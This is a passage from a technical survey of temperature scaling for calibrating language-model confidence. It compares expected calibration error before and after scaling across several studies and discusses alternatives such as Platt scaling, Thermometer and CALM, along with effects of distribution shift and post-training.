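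Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and showed the result as curves, without ECE values, so the share of the error removed can't be compared with that in other studies. The result is still useful evidence because one temperature worked for three separate evaluations, whereas most later studies fit a new temperature for each task. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

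Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gives a more exact answer for newer models. Hu tested six open models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public safety benchmarks. Each model answered A to flag an item or B to let it pass. Its confidence was the larger of the two letters' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the pooled items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

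All six models were overconfident. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and a temperature of 9 lowers a confidence of 99% to 62%. Scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Calculated from the average errors before and after scaling, the share of the error removed was between 62% and 82%.

Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Before temperature scaling, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for all six models. After scaling, the token probabilities had the lower ECE for every model except OLMo-2-7B, where they scored 0.048 and stated confidence scored 0.040. The comparison is approximate because the scaled figures come from half the items and the stated-confidence figures come from all of them.

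Llama-3.1-8B had the largest residual error, 0.118. It flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, so it was right 54% of the time. Before scaling, its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. Dividing the logits by 9 greatly lowers the model's confidence but cannot correct its tendency to over-flag, which would require an offset. That tendency probably accounts for much of the remaining error.

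Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, report figures for newer and larger open models. They studied software that must pick one of several fixed options, such as paying, holding or rejecting an invoice. Their main test used 2,000 such decisions from four simulated workflows. A smaller model supplied the reference answers, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. They fitted one temperature for each of three question types, using separate training cases, so their fix is slightly more flexible than a single temperature.

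When confidence was read from the probabilities of the option labels, Gemma-4-31B put at least 0.999 on its top option in 78% of the decisions, although its accuracy was only 74%. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.244 to 0.064, a 74% reduction. Qwen3.6-27B had nearly the same accuracy, but its ECE started at 0.061 and fell to 0.029, a 52% reduction. When the same model instead wrote out a probability for each option, its ECE started at 0.126 and scaling halved it. Scaling removed only 22% of the ECE for the smaller Qwen3-14B, which also wrote out its probabilities.

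Almost all the published figures come from open models, because fitting a temperature requires a probability for each option. OpenAI does not release token probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, for instance, so Hu could not compute this kind of ECE for it. Jev, a commercial model that Rafe and Das tested, does return option probabilities. It was already well calibrated on the workflow decisions, and scaling only reduced its ECE from 0.033 to 0.032.

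### Agreement between repeated answers

When a model answers an open question, the temperature acts on every token it writes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, by Tom Lamb and three colleagues, shows how much this scaling reduces the error in confidence estimated from sampled answers.

The experiment used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions without a supporting passage, and questions from SQuAD with the relevant passage provided. Each model produced ten answers per question, and a second, smaller model grouped them by meaning to give the sampled-answer confidence. Lamb and colleagues fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions per dataset, then measured ECE on 2,000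 others, using bins with equal numbers of questions.

On the two datasets without a passage, scaling greatly reduced calibration error compared with sampling at a temperature of 1. ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.057 for Llama on Natural Questions and from 0.308 to 0.080 for Qwen on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, where the models were right about 95% of the time and started with an ECE of 0.06 or less, scaling increased the error for all three models.

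The single temperature beat two more complicated methods. One fitted a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, and the other trained a small network to choose a temperature at each position in the text. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the remaining calibration error was 0.170 with the first method, 0.204 with the second, and 0.080 with the single temperature.

Lamb and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which is averaged over all tokens. Most tokens in an answer are filler, such as articles and punctuation, so a flexible method can greatly lower its average loss by getting those right, with little benefit for the few tokens that carry the meaning. A single temperature cannot adjust filler separately because it applies to every token. Consistent with this explanation, the position-by-position method often reached a training loss near zero but still produced poorly calibrated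 answers.

The comparison with the vocabulary-wide method is weaker evidence. For Llama and Qwen, that method's errors on all three question sets were within about 0.01 of those of an untrained baseline that sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so it may have done worse because the fit hardly changed the model.

The baseline errors are also hard to reconcile with the fitted temperatures, which were all above 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 should make answers agree more often and so make an overconfident model look worse, but it gave much lower errors than sampling at 1 on both question sets without a passage. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the error was 0.062 at 0.5, 0.175 at 1 and 0.064 at the fitted temperature of 1.18. A change from 1 to 1.18 is too small to explain the drop from 0.175 to 0.064. The baseline at 1 may have differed from the scaled runs in something besides temperature, which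 would make the share of error removed look too large. Measured from the 0.5 baseline, the shares on these two question sets range from −3% to 64%.

### The results side by side

For Lamb and colleagues, the table uses the baseline at a temperature of 1.

| Study | Model | Task | Source of confidence | T | ECE before | ECE after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 images | Class probability | – | 0.1653 | 0.0126 | 92% |
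| Guo and colleagues | DenseNet-161 | ImageNet images | Class probability | – | 0.0628 | 0.0199 | 68% |
| Guo and colleagues | Text classifier | News, 20 categories | Class probability | – | 0.0802 | 0.0411 | 49% |
| Guo and colleagues | Text classifier | Reuters news | Class probability | – | 0.0085 | 0.0091 | −7% |
| Kadavath and colleagues | RLHF models | Three evaluations | Option probability | 2.5 | Curves only | Curves only | – |
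| Hu | Mistral-7B | Moderation | Option probability | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 82% |
| Hu | Gemma-2-9B | Moderation | Option probability | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 78% |
| Hu | Qwen2.5-7B | Moderation | Option probability | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 74% |
| Hu | Qwen2.5-32B | Moderation | Option probability | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 70% |
| Hu | Llama-3.1-8B | Moderation | Option probability | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 68% |
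| Hu | OLMo-2-7B | Moderation | Option probability | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 62% |
| Rafe and Das | Gemma-4-31B | Workflow decisions | Option probability | One per question type | 0.244 | 0.064 | 74% |
| Rafe and Das | Qwen3.6-27B | Workflow decisions | Option probability | One per question type | 0.061 | 0.029 | 52% |
| Rafe and Das | Qwen3.6-27B | Workflow decisions | Stated | One per question type | 0.126 | 0.063 | 50% |
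| Rafe and Das | Qwen3-14B | Workflow decisions | Stated | One per question type | 0.117 | 0.091 | 22% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | Sampled answers | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.057 | 84% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Ministral-8B | Natural Questions | Sampled answers | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.055 | 82% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | Sampled answers | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.155 | 68% |
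| Lamb and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | Sampled answers | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.080 | 74% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | Sampled answers | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.049 | 73% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Ministral-8B | TriviaQA | Sampled answers | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.064 | 63% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD | Sampled answers | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −4% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SQuAD | Sampled answers | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.058 | −14% |
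| Lamb and colleagues | Ministral-8B | SQuAD | Sampled answers | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.104 | −73% |

For language models whose option probabilities started with an ECE above 0.1, a single temperature removed between 62% and 82% of that error. Stated confidence improved less in the two cases here. For language models that started below 0.1, the effect ranged from a 52% reduction in ECE to a 73% increase.

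### Choosing the starting point

The share of error removed depends on what counts as "before", and the puzzle about the 0.5 baseline is one case of this. Rafe and Das give another example from Kev-9B, an open model built to return probabilities over fixed options. Its developer ships it with a temperature of 2.30. On a test with 150 options, the shipped model had an ECE of 0.377, and a newly fitted temperature cut this to 0.046, an apparent reduction of 88%. But without the shipped temperature, the model's ECE was only 0.051. The new temperature removed about 10% of that error, so most of the 88% came from undoing the developer's correction, which didn't suit this test.

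The share of error removed also depends on which quantity the fit minimises. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude by minimising ECE instead of log loss. This tends to increase the share, because ECE is then both the target and the score, but the advantage was small in the earlier example with 200 questions.

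### Fitting and testing on the same task

In nearly every row of the table, the temperature is fitted on questions that resemble the test questions. Guo and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution. Hu splits one pool of items at random, so each half contains the same seven benchmarks in about the same proportions. Lamb and colleagues fit a separate temperature for every model and dataset. They defend this as ordinary practice, like lightly fine-tuning a model for each new domain, and it takes little effort if labelled questions are available.

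The shares therefore show how much of the error a developer can expect to remove in a favourable case, where the labelled examples match the questions the model will be given in use. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* claims that a fitted temperature is highly specific to its dataset and generalises poorly to others, and the temperatures in the table do vary with the task, even for the same model.

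Pooling answers from several tasks can make the improvement look even larger. Rafe and Das also tested four social-science tasks, such as judging the politeness of a request, and fitted a temperature for each. When the answers to all four tasks were binned together, the ECE of Qwen3.6-27B's option probabilities fell from 0.312 to 0.035, a reduction of 89%. For the purpose-built decision models, Rafe and Das report both pooled and per-task error. After scaling, the pooled ECE was between 0.026 and 0.038, but the ECE within single tasks was between 0.031 and 0.105, because pooling had let some overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another.

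Those tasks also show that temperature scaling can lower a model's ECE without making the model more useful. On three of the four, no model did well without training on the task's own labels. If a model is confident but does little better than guessing, a high temperature removes most of its ECE by pushing its probabilities closer together. The test with 150 options was a more extreme case. Its option text was too long for Laya, a small multilingual model, which got 0.5% of the answers right, about the rate of random guessing. After scaling, Laya had an ECE of 0.010, the lowest of all the decision models.

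### The floor under measured ECE

Because small samples inflate ECE, a repair can also look less complete than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model's N answers fall evenly into K bins, each bin's accuracy strays from its confidence with a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)K/N), where a is the accuracy. Ignoring the sign, the average size of such a deviation is about 0.8 standard deviations. The measured error is therefore roughly

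ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(K × a(1 − a) / N)

This floor has little effect on the error before scaling. If a model is clearly overconfident in every bin, the gaps between confidence and accuracy all have the same sign, and chance makes some a little larger and others a little smaller. After successful scaling, the true gaps are small, so most of the measured error comes from chance. The largest fraction of the measured error that scaling can be expected to remove is therefore about 1 − (floor / starting ECE).

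Hu's test halves had about 700 items each. At that size, a perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy would still show an error of about 0.03 by chance if its answers filled five bins, and 0.04 if they filled ten. Mistral-7B had roughly that accuracy and started at 0.198, so even a perfect fix would have removed only about 80% to 85% of its measured error. One temperature removed 82%. OLMo-2-7B was less accurate and started at 0.125, which puts its limit between 64% and 75%, and one temperature removed 62%. Most of the 20-point gap between the two models in the table comes from their different starting errors. For both, the remaining error is close to what chance alone would produce.

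Chance can't explain Llama-3.1-8B's residual error of 0.118, or the 0.064 that remained for Gemma-4-31B on the workflow decisions. With 2,000 answers in ten bins and Gemma's accuracy of 74%, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.025. Qwen3.6-27B had nearly the same accuracy and the same chance error, and it ended at 0.029, close to the limit of what the test could detect. Scaling removed 52% of Qwen's error and 74% of Gemma's, but Qwen still ended up better calibrated.

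### When there is little to repair

When the starting error is small, the share of it that temperature scaling removes is unstable, because a tiny change in the remaining error is a large percentage of the starting error. The 7% rise on Reuters and the small increases for Llama and Qwen on SQuAD are examples.

Mistral's increase on SQuAD, from 0.060 to 0.104, is too large for that explanation, since the floor there is only about 0.013. The fitting procedure may be partly responsible. It adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, and a temperature that calibrates those may not calibrate the agreement between whole answers. The doubtful baseline makes it hard to tell how much of the increase the temperature caused.

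Temperature scaling can also help less after fine-tuning. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) describes training open language models to return probabilities over fixed options. After this training, the fitted temperatures were much closer to 1 and the improvements from scaling were smaller. Many of the temperatures for the trained Qwen models were below 1, which would have made the models more confident, and such temperatures did not always carry over to the test benchmark. The researchers therefore raised every fitted temperature below 1 to 1, a safeguard that Mattei and Loureiro recommend. For those models, scaling leaves the probabilities unchanged.

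## Where one temperature is not enough

Suppose a model answers 100 law questions and 100 chemistry questions, all with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 60 of the law questions and 80 of the chemistry questions right. Its ECE over the 200 answers is 0.20. A fitted temperature of about 2.6 lowers every confidence to 0.7, the model's overall accuracy, so the ECE falls to zero. However, the model is still overconfident by 0.1 on law and is now underconfident by 0.1 on chemistry.

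| | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, before | Confidence minus accuracy, after | Temperature the subject needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 5.42 |
| Chemistry | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 1.58 |
| Both together | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0 | 2.59 |

The model is still overconfident about law. In chemistry it went from 0.10 overconfident to 0.10 underconfident, so someone who asks only about chemistry gets no better calibration. The single temperature removed all of the pooled error but only half of the average error within subjects, which fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

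A separate temperature for each subject would remove the remaining error and also improve discrimination. With confidences of 0.6 for law and 0.8 for chemistry, AUROC over the 200 answers rises from 0.5 to 0.62, because the chemistry answers, which are more often right, now have higher confidence. A single temperature can't do this, since answers that start with equal confidence still have equal confidence after scaling.

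Calibration within groups is a stricter condition than the one in the first section:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p, for every p and every group g.

Multicalibration is a demanding standard that requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. With the same bins, pooled expected calibration error (ECE) cannot exceed the size-weighted average of the groups' own ECEs. A low pooled ECE is therefore weak evidence that any one group is well calibrated.

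### How far the best temperature moves between tasks

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured how much the best temperature depends on the task. The study ran eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions where common misconceptions lead to a wrong answer. Each model answered with a letter and gave its confidence as a whole number. For each model and test, Shen chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on 200 questions and evaluated it on the rest.

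For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-4B, it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. The gaps between these temperatures somewhat exaggerate the difference in their effects, because very high temperatures all push confidence close to 0.5. With Gemma3-4B's temperatures, a stated confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.66 on ARC and 0.51 on TruthfulQA. With Qwen2.5-7B's, it becomes 0.91 and 0.56. Qwen2.5-7B answers 88% of the ARC questions correctly, so using its TruthfulQA temperature on ARC would make it badly underconfident.

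Shen also tried sharing temperatures. Across 14 of the 22 combinations of model and test, the average ECE without scaling was 0.224. A single shared temperature reduced it to 0.157, one per test to 0.155, and one per combination to 0.072. The other eight combinations had a different problem, described below. Shen concludes that knowing the task alone helps very little and that knowing the model halves the error. But the comparison doesn't include one temperature per model, and the gaps between the two tests for a single model suggest that both the model and the test matter.

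### Rescaling a stated number

Stated confidence comes without logits, so Shen converts each stated number into log-odds, divides by T and converts back.

*Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the easy mistake of putting stated probabilities into the softmax as though they were logits. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so the softmax flattens them. Even at a temperature of 1, stated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.69 and 0.31. Recovering logits from the probabilities first, as Shen does, avoids the problem.

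The case for using stated confidence goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Since many of these models did not offer token probabilities, the paper compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. On a set of science exam questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 with sampled answers and 0.201 with stated confidence. A fitted temperature lowered these to 0.165 and 0.084. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, with a probability for each, lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.056 without scaling. The idea of asking for several guesses came from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

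Some of the advantage after scaling may come from the comparison method, because no temperature can lower a confidence of exactly 1. Sampled-answer confidence is 1 whenever all ten samples agree, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. A stated confidence of 100% has the same problem, but this happens less often with a model that usually states 90% or 95%.

In 2023, the advantage of stated confidence did not hold for every model. When Claude 1 gave a single guess on the science questions, its ECE was 0.265 with stated confidence and 0.216 with sampled answers. Tian and colleagues found much less consistent gains for Llama-2-70B-Chat. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat on exam questions in 57 subjects and reported an ECE of 0.315 for stated confidence, worse than the 0.260 for token probabilities. Hu's moderation results suggest that much of the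 advantage disappears once the token probabilities are scaled with their own temperature. Stated confidence is still useful when a model returns only text.

One weakness of stated confidence is that models use a narrow range of numbers. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) found that models trained on human preferences tended to state confidence of 70% to 90% despite large differences in accuracy. In Shen's study, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and test, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models looked better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to the confidence levels that all the models stated.

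Shen's models used about 20 distinct confidence values per test on average. This clustering probably arises because the models state their confidence as text. They always wrote the answer to which they assigned the highest probability, so they would write "90" whether it was slightly or much more probable than "80". Round numbers are also common in the text that models are trained on.

Rescaling cannot separate answers that have the same stated confidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 500 questions and gets 350 right. Any function of the stated confidence gives all 500 answers the same new value. The best value is 70%, which calibrates the group but does not distinguish the 150 wrong answers from the right ones. Gemma3-12B was right on 89% of the ARC questions, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.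 No model in the study had an AUROC above 0.66.

### When confidence cannot fall far enough

The eight combinations that Shen left out of the comparison of shared temperatures had all reached the search limit of T = 100. Stated confidence treats an answer as either right or wrong, so, as with any two-option question, no temperature can take it from above 0.5 to below. If every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, the average confidence exceeds the accuracy at any temperature. ECE is at least as large as the difference between those two averages, so

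ECE > 0.5 − accuracy.

Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA, which gives a limit of 0.276. Its ECE after scaling was 0.283.

Platt scaling can take confidence below 0.5 because it adds an offset to the log-odds. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, the ECE was 0.687 before scaling, 0.262 with the best temperature and 0.030 with Platt scaling. The averages over all 22 combinations were 0.343, 0.122 and 0.055. Both methods used the same 200 labelled questions, so the second parameter removed more than half of the average ECE that remained after temperature scaling without requiring more labels. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in 15 combinations and the higher one in six. It does not change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same.

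### Predicting a temperature for each task

Fitting a temperature to each task requires labelled questions from that task, and developers often have none. Thermometer, a method by Shen and colleagues, predicts the temperature from unlabelled questions. For each question, a small neural network takes the internal representation from which the language model computes its logits and uses it to predict a temperature. The average of these predictions becomes the temperature for the whole task.

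The researchers train the small network on other tasks with known answers, minimising the log loss of the rescaled probabilities plus a mild penalty for extreme temperatures. The language model's weights and chosen answers stay the same. The method makes the model only about 0.5% slower.

The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer on 56 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. For comparison, they fitted a single temperature to the same 56 subjects each time.

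| Average over 57 subjects | ECE | Log loss | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.260 | 1.760 | 0.191 |
| One temperature from the other subjects | 0.119 | 1.253 | 0.166 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 1.220 | 0.162 |
| Temperature fitted to the subject's own labels | 0.062 | 1.205 | 0.161 |

Thermometer removed 34% of the ECE that the single temperature had left. The last row uses the test labels, so its ECE of 0.062 is about the lowest that any choice of temperature could reach. Much of that is probably chance, because MMLU has roughly 250 test questions per subject. With that many questions, a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy near one half would show an ECE of about 0.06 if its answers filled five bins.

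The benefit looks smaller on log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Fitting each subject separately lowered log loss by 0.555. The single temperature fitted on other subjects achieved 91% of that reduction, and Thermometer achieved 97%.

Thermometer's gains were also smaller on other tests. For free-form questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and calibrated the probability of "yes". Across six datasets, the ECE was 0.071 with a single temperature fitted on other tasks and 0.065 with Thermometer, a difference within the margin of error. A temperature fitted to each dataset's own labels reduced it to 0.029. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, Thermometer did about as well as the single temperature for this model but clearly better for another, FLAN-T5-XL.

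A temperature that suits a whole subject can still be wrong for groups within it. Shen and colleagues also measured calibration separately for the answers A, B, C and D. By this stricter measure, even temperatures fitted to each subject's own labels left an error of 0.123, about twice the ordinary ECE. Splitting the answers into smaller groups increases the part of the measured error that is due to chance, so the true difference is smaller.

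Using the small network's proposals one question at a time, instead of averaging them over the task, gave slightly worse calibration. A single proposal is noisy, and averaging removes much of the noise.

### A temperature for each token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, give every token its own temperature. They argue that few of the tokens in most answers carry facts, so a single temperature fitted to all tokens mostly suits the ones that don't. Their method adds one layer, which takes the model's internal representation of the text so far and outputs a temperature for the next token. All the candidates for that token share the temperature, so their ranking does not change.

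They trained the layer on general instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Because ordinary log loss can teach such a layer to raise confidence on tokens the model gets wrong, they used it only where the model's top token matched the one in GPT-4's answer. Elsewhere, they trained the layer to make the probabilities more equal. This combined loss left Llama-2-7B-Chat with an ECE of 0.125 on MMLU, compared with 0.149 and 0.226 for two more conventional losses.

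The table gives ECE with no scaling, with one temperature and with adaptive temperatures, in that order.

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.298, 0.270, 0.125 | 0.221, 0.187, 0.069 | 0.507, 0.492, 0.197 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.141, 0.093, 0.050 | 0.272, 0.269, 0.254 | 0.372, 0.313, 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.228, 0.175, 0.092 | 0.150, 0.065, 0.061 | 0.484, 0.443, 0.192 |

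The adaptive method removed between 6% and 63% of the ECE left by one temperature, with a median of 47%. But the single temperature is a weak baseline, because Xie and colleagues fitted it to the same general instructions. On MMLU, that temperature removed only 9% of the error for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the Thermometer experiment, a single temperature fitted to other exam subjects lowered the same model's error to 0.119, slightly below the adaptive method's 0.125. The Thermometer experiment also averages the error within each subject, which is a harder test than the pooled error that Xie and colleagues report. Choosing better fitting questions therefore reduced the error at least as much as adding the extra layer did.

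ECE also doesn't show one failure of the adaptive method. For Llama-2-13B-Chat on TriviaQA, the method lowered ECE from 0.065 to 0.061 but raised the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.200, the same as with no scaling.

This same position-by-position method did worse than a single temperature in Lamb and colleagues' experiments. The two studies measure confidence differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their fitting data also differ, since Lamb and colleagues fitted every method to questions from the dataset used for testing. The extra flexibility may help mainly when the fitting data do not match the test data.

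### When the questions change

A fitted temperature corrects for the model's overconfidence on the fitting data. In the example at the start of this section, a temperature of 2.6 lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.7. If accuracy then falls to 50% on harder questions, the model is overconfident by 0.20, still less than the 0.40 without scaling. If accuracy is 90% on easier questions, the original confidence is correct and the scaled confidence is 0.20 too low.

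In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), the best-known test of such distribution shift, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary images and then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept ECE low for slight distortions. The error rose considerably as the distortions grew stronger, though scaling still helped compared with no scaling. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but few developers could afford to train a large language model five times.

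In another test, on 37 million records of online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categories in each record with random ones to imitate how such data change over time. The temperature-scaled network had a worse Brier score than the unscaled one.

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) proposes adjusting the correction to how much the data has shifted. The method corrupts familiar data and compares the model's outputs on the corrupted data with its outputs on the new data, which does not need to be labelled. Thermometer similarly infers its correction from unlabelled questions.

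*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* tests four language models on multiple-choice exam questions and compares temperatures fitted to general instructions with temperatures fitted to 1,000 similar exam questions. It also introduces CALM, a method that retrains the model. The table shows ECE.

| | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 | 0.171 |
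| One temperature, general instructions | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 | 0.170 |
| One temperature, similar questions | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| CALM, general instructions | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| CALM, similar questions | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 | 0.138 |

A single temperature fitted to general instructions reduced calibration error for two models and increased it for two, leaving the average almost unchanged. When fitted to questions similar to the test questions, a single temperature removed about three quarters of the average error. For the Llama model, the remaining error differed by a factor of eleven depending on which data the temperature was fitted to.

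CALM is called bilevel because it runs one optimisation inside another. The inner one fine-tunes the model's weights to minimise a version of log loss in which every token in the vocabulary has its own multiplier and offset. The outer one adjusts those multipliers and offsets to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on a separate set of questions, which makes the model less confident. It doesn't need the answers to those questions. On its own, the outer optimisation would push the model towards treating all options as equally likely, which the inner one is meant to prevent.

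CALM had a lower error than the single temperature for three of the four models when the training data did not match the test, but a higher error for all four when they did match. CALM can also lower accuracy. After training on general instructions, Mistral's accuracy on the exam questions dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the Llama model lost an average of 5.8 percentage points on five other benchmarks. Results for these two models also varied considerably between training runs.

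Distribution shift also affects decisions based on confidence. Shen used ARC to choose a confidence threshold for each of five models, aiming to keep errors to 20% of the questions the model answered. Above the threshold the model would answer, and below it the model would pass the question to a person. On TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit. Using a separate temperature for each test reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 percentage points to 0.9. Llama3.1-8B exceeded the limit by about 30 points with or without a separate temperature, because its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

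### Errors that more temperatures cannot fix

Every method that only changes temperatures keeps the model's ranking of options at each step, so using more temperatures can't correct a wrong ranking. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* shows this for a different kind of calibration, in which a model has to produce random outputs with requested frequencies. Suppose the requested distribution makes 3 the most likely number, but the model gives 7 a higher probability. A high temperature can make the two almost equally likely, but it can't make 3 more likely than 7.

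The researchers fine-tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers from 24 families of probability distributions and tested them on 12 other families. They measured how far, on average, the sampled numbers were from where they would fall under the target distribution, relative to the target's spread. For Qwen3-14B, choosing the best temperature for each request reduced this error from 0.246 at a temperature of 1 to 0.133. The two fine-tuned versions had lower errors, 0.097 and 0.116.

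This training needed no human labels, since the correct frequencies follow from the mathematics of each distribution. But it damaged some other abilities. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems fell from 62% to 2% or 3%, depending on the version, while Gemma-3-12B's fell by at most four percentage points.

Labels can also limit a fit, because a single label per question hides any disagreement about the right answer. If 60 of 100 annotators choose one answer and the label records only that answer, the fit rewards a model for being certain where people were divided. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that temperatures fitted to single labels left a calibration gap in all nine of its test configurations. The gap was about thirty times larger for language than for images, although the language models were small, with at most 340 million parameters. Isotonic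 regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising step function, showed the same pattern. Closing the gap would therefore probably take several annotations per question.

### How much of the residual the alternatives remove

The table compares each alternative with the single temperature from the same study. It averages over models and tests where a study has several.

| Alternative | ECE with one temperature | ECE with the alternative | Share of residual removed | Labelled data |
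|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature for each MMLU subject | 0.119 | 0.062 | 48% | The subject's own questions |
| Thermometer, MMLU | 0.119 | 0.078 | 34% | 56 other subjects |
| Thermometer, free-form answers | 0.071 | 0.065 | 8% | Six other datasets |
| A temperature for each model and test, stated confidence | 0.157 | 0.072 | 54% | 200 questions for each |
| Platt scaling, stated confidence | 0.122 | 0.055 | 55% | The same 200 questions |
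| Adaptive Temperature Scaling | 0.256 | 0.134 | 48% | General instructions with answers |
| CALM, general instructions | 0.170 | 0.078 | 54% | General instructions with answers |
| CALM, similar questions | 0.042 | 0.138 | −231% | 2,000 similar questions |

Most of the alternatives remove between a third and a little over half of the error that a single temperature leaves. In nearly all of these cases, the temperature was fitted on other tasks or shared across several, so much of the error they remove comes from that mismatch. Only Platt scaling improved on temperatures already fitted on matching questions, mostly where accuracy was below 50%.

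A few labelled questions can often fix a mismatch with less effort than a new method. On MMLU, Shen and colleagues found that Thermometer did better than fitting a temperature directly only when a subject had fewer than about thirty labelled questions. Checking the result takes far more labelled questions. Roelofs and colleagues' estimates imply that detecting even errors of about 10 percentage points requires 500 labelled answers per subject, so checking all 57 subjects would require about 28,500.

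## Why post-training makes models overconfident

Base models tend to be well calibrated, and post-training tends to make them overconfident. If post-training raised every probability to the same power and renormalised, a single temperature would reverse the change exactly. Any other change can leave an error that no temperature removes, so how well temperature scaling works depends on what caused the overconfidence.

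### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Training a base model minimises log loss on the next token, which doesn't obviously calibrate the model's confidence in whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures that confidence by sampling answers, and explains why it is often calibrated anyway.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every text that expresses its most common answer (the leading group) by one factor, e^τ, and renormalising. With confidence c and accuracy a, the average log loss on those questions changes by

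log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ

and the slope of this at τ = 0 is c − a. An overconfident model therefore gains by shrinking the leading group a little, and an underconfident one gains by enlarging it. Neither change helps when c = a. In the example, the best adjustment brings confidence down to 0.6 and saves 0.023 of log loss per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general statement: a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such remapping of its confidence would lower its loss.

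The argument then assumes that training has already found every improvement that is easy to learn. This is plausible for language models, because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often kept training for accuracy after the held-out loss started to rise, which would explain why some of those networks were so overconfident.

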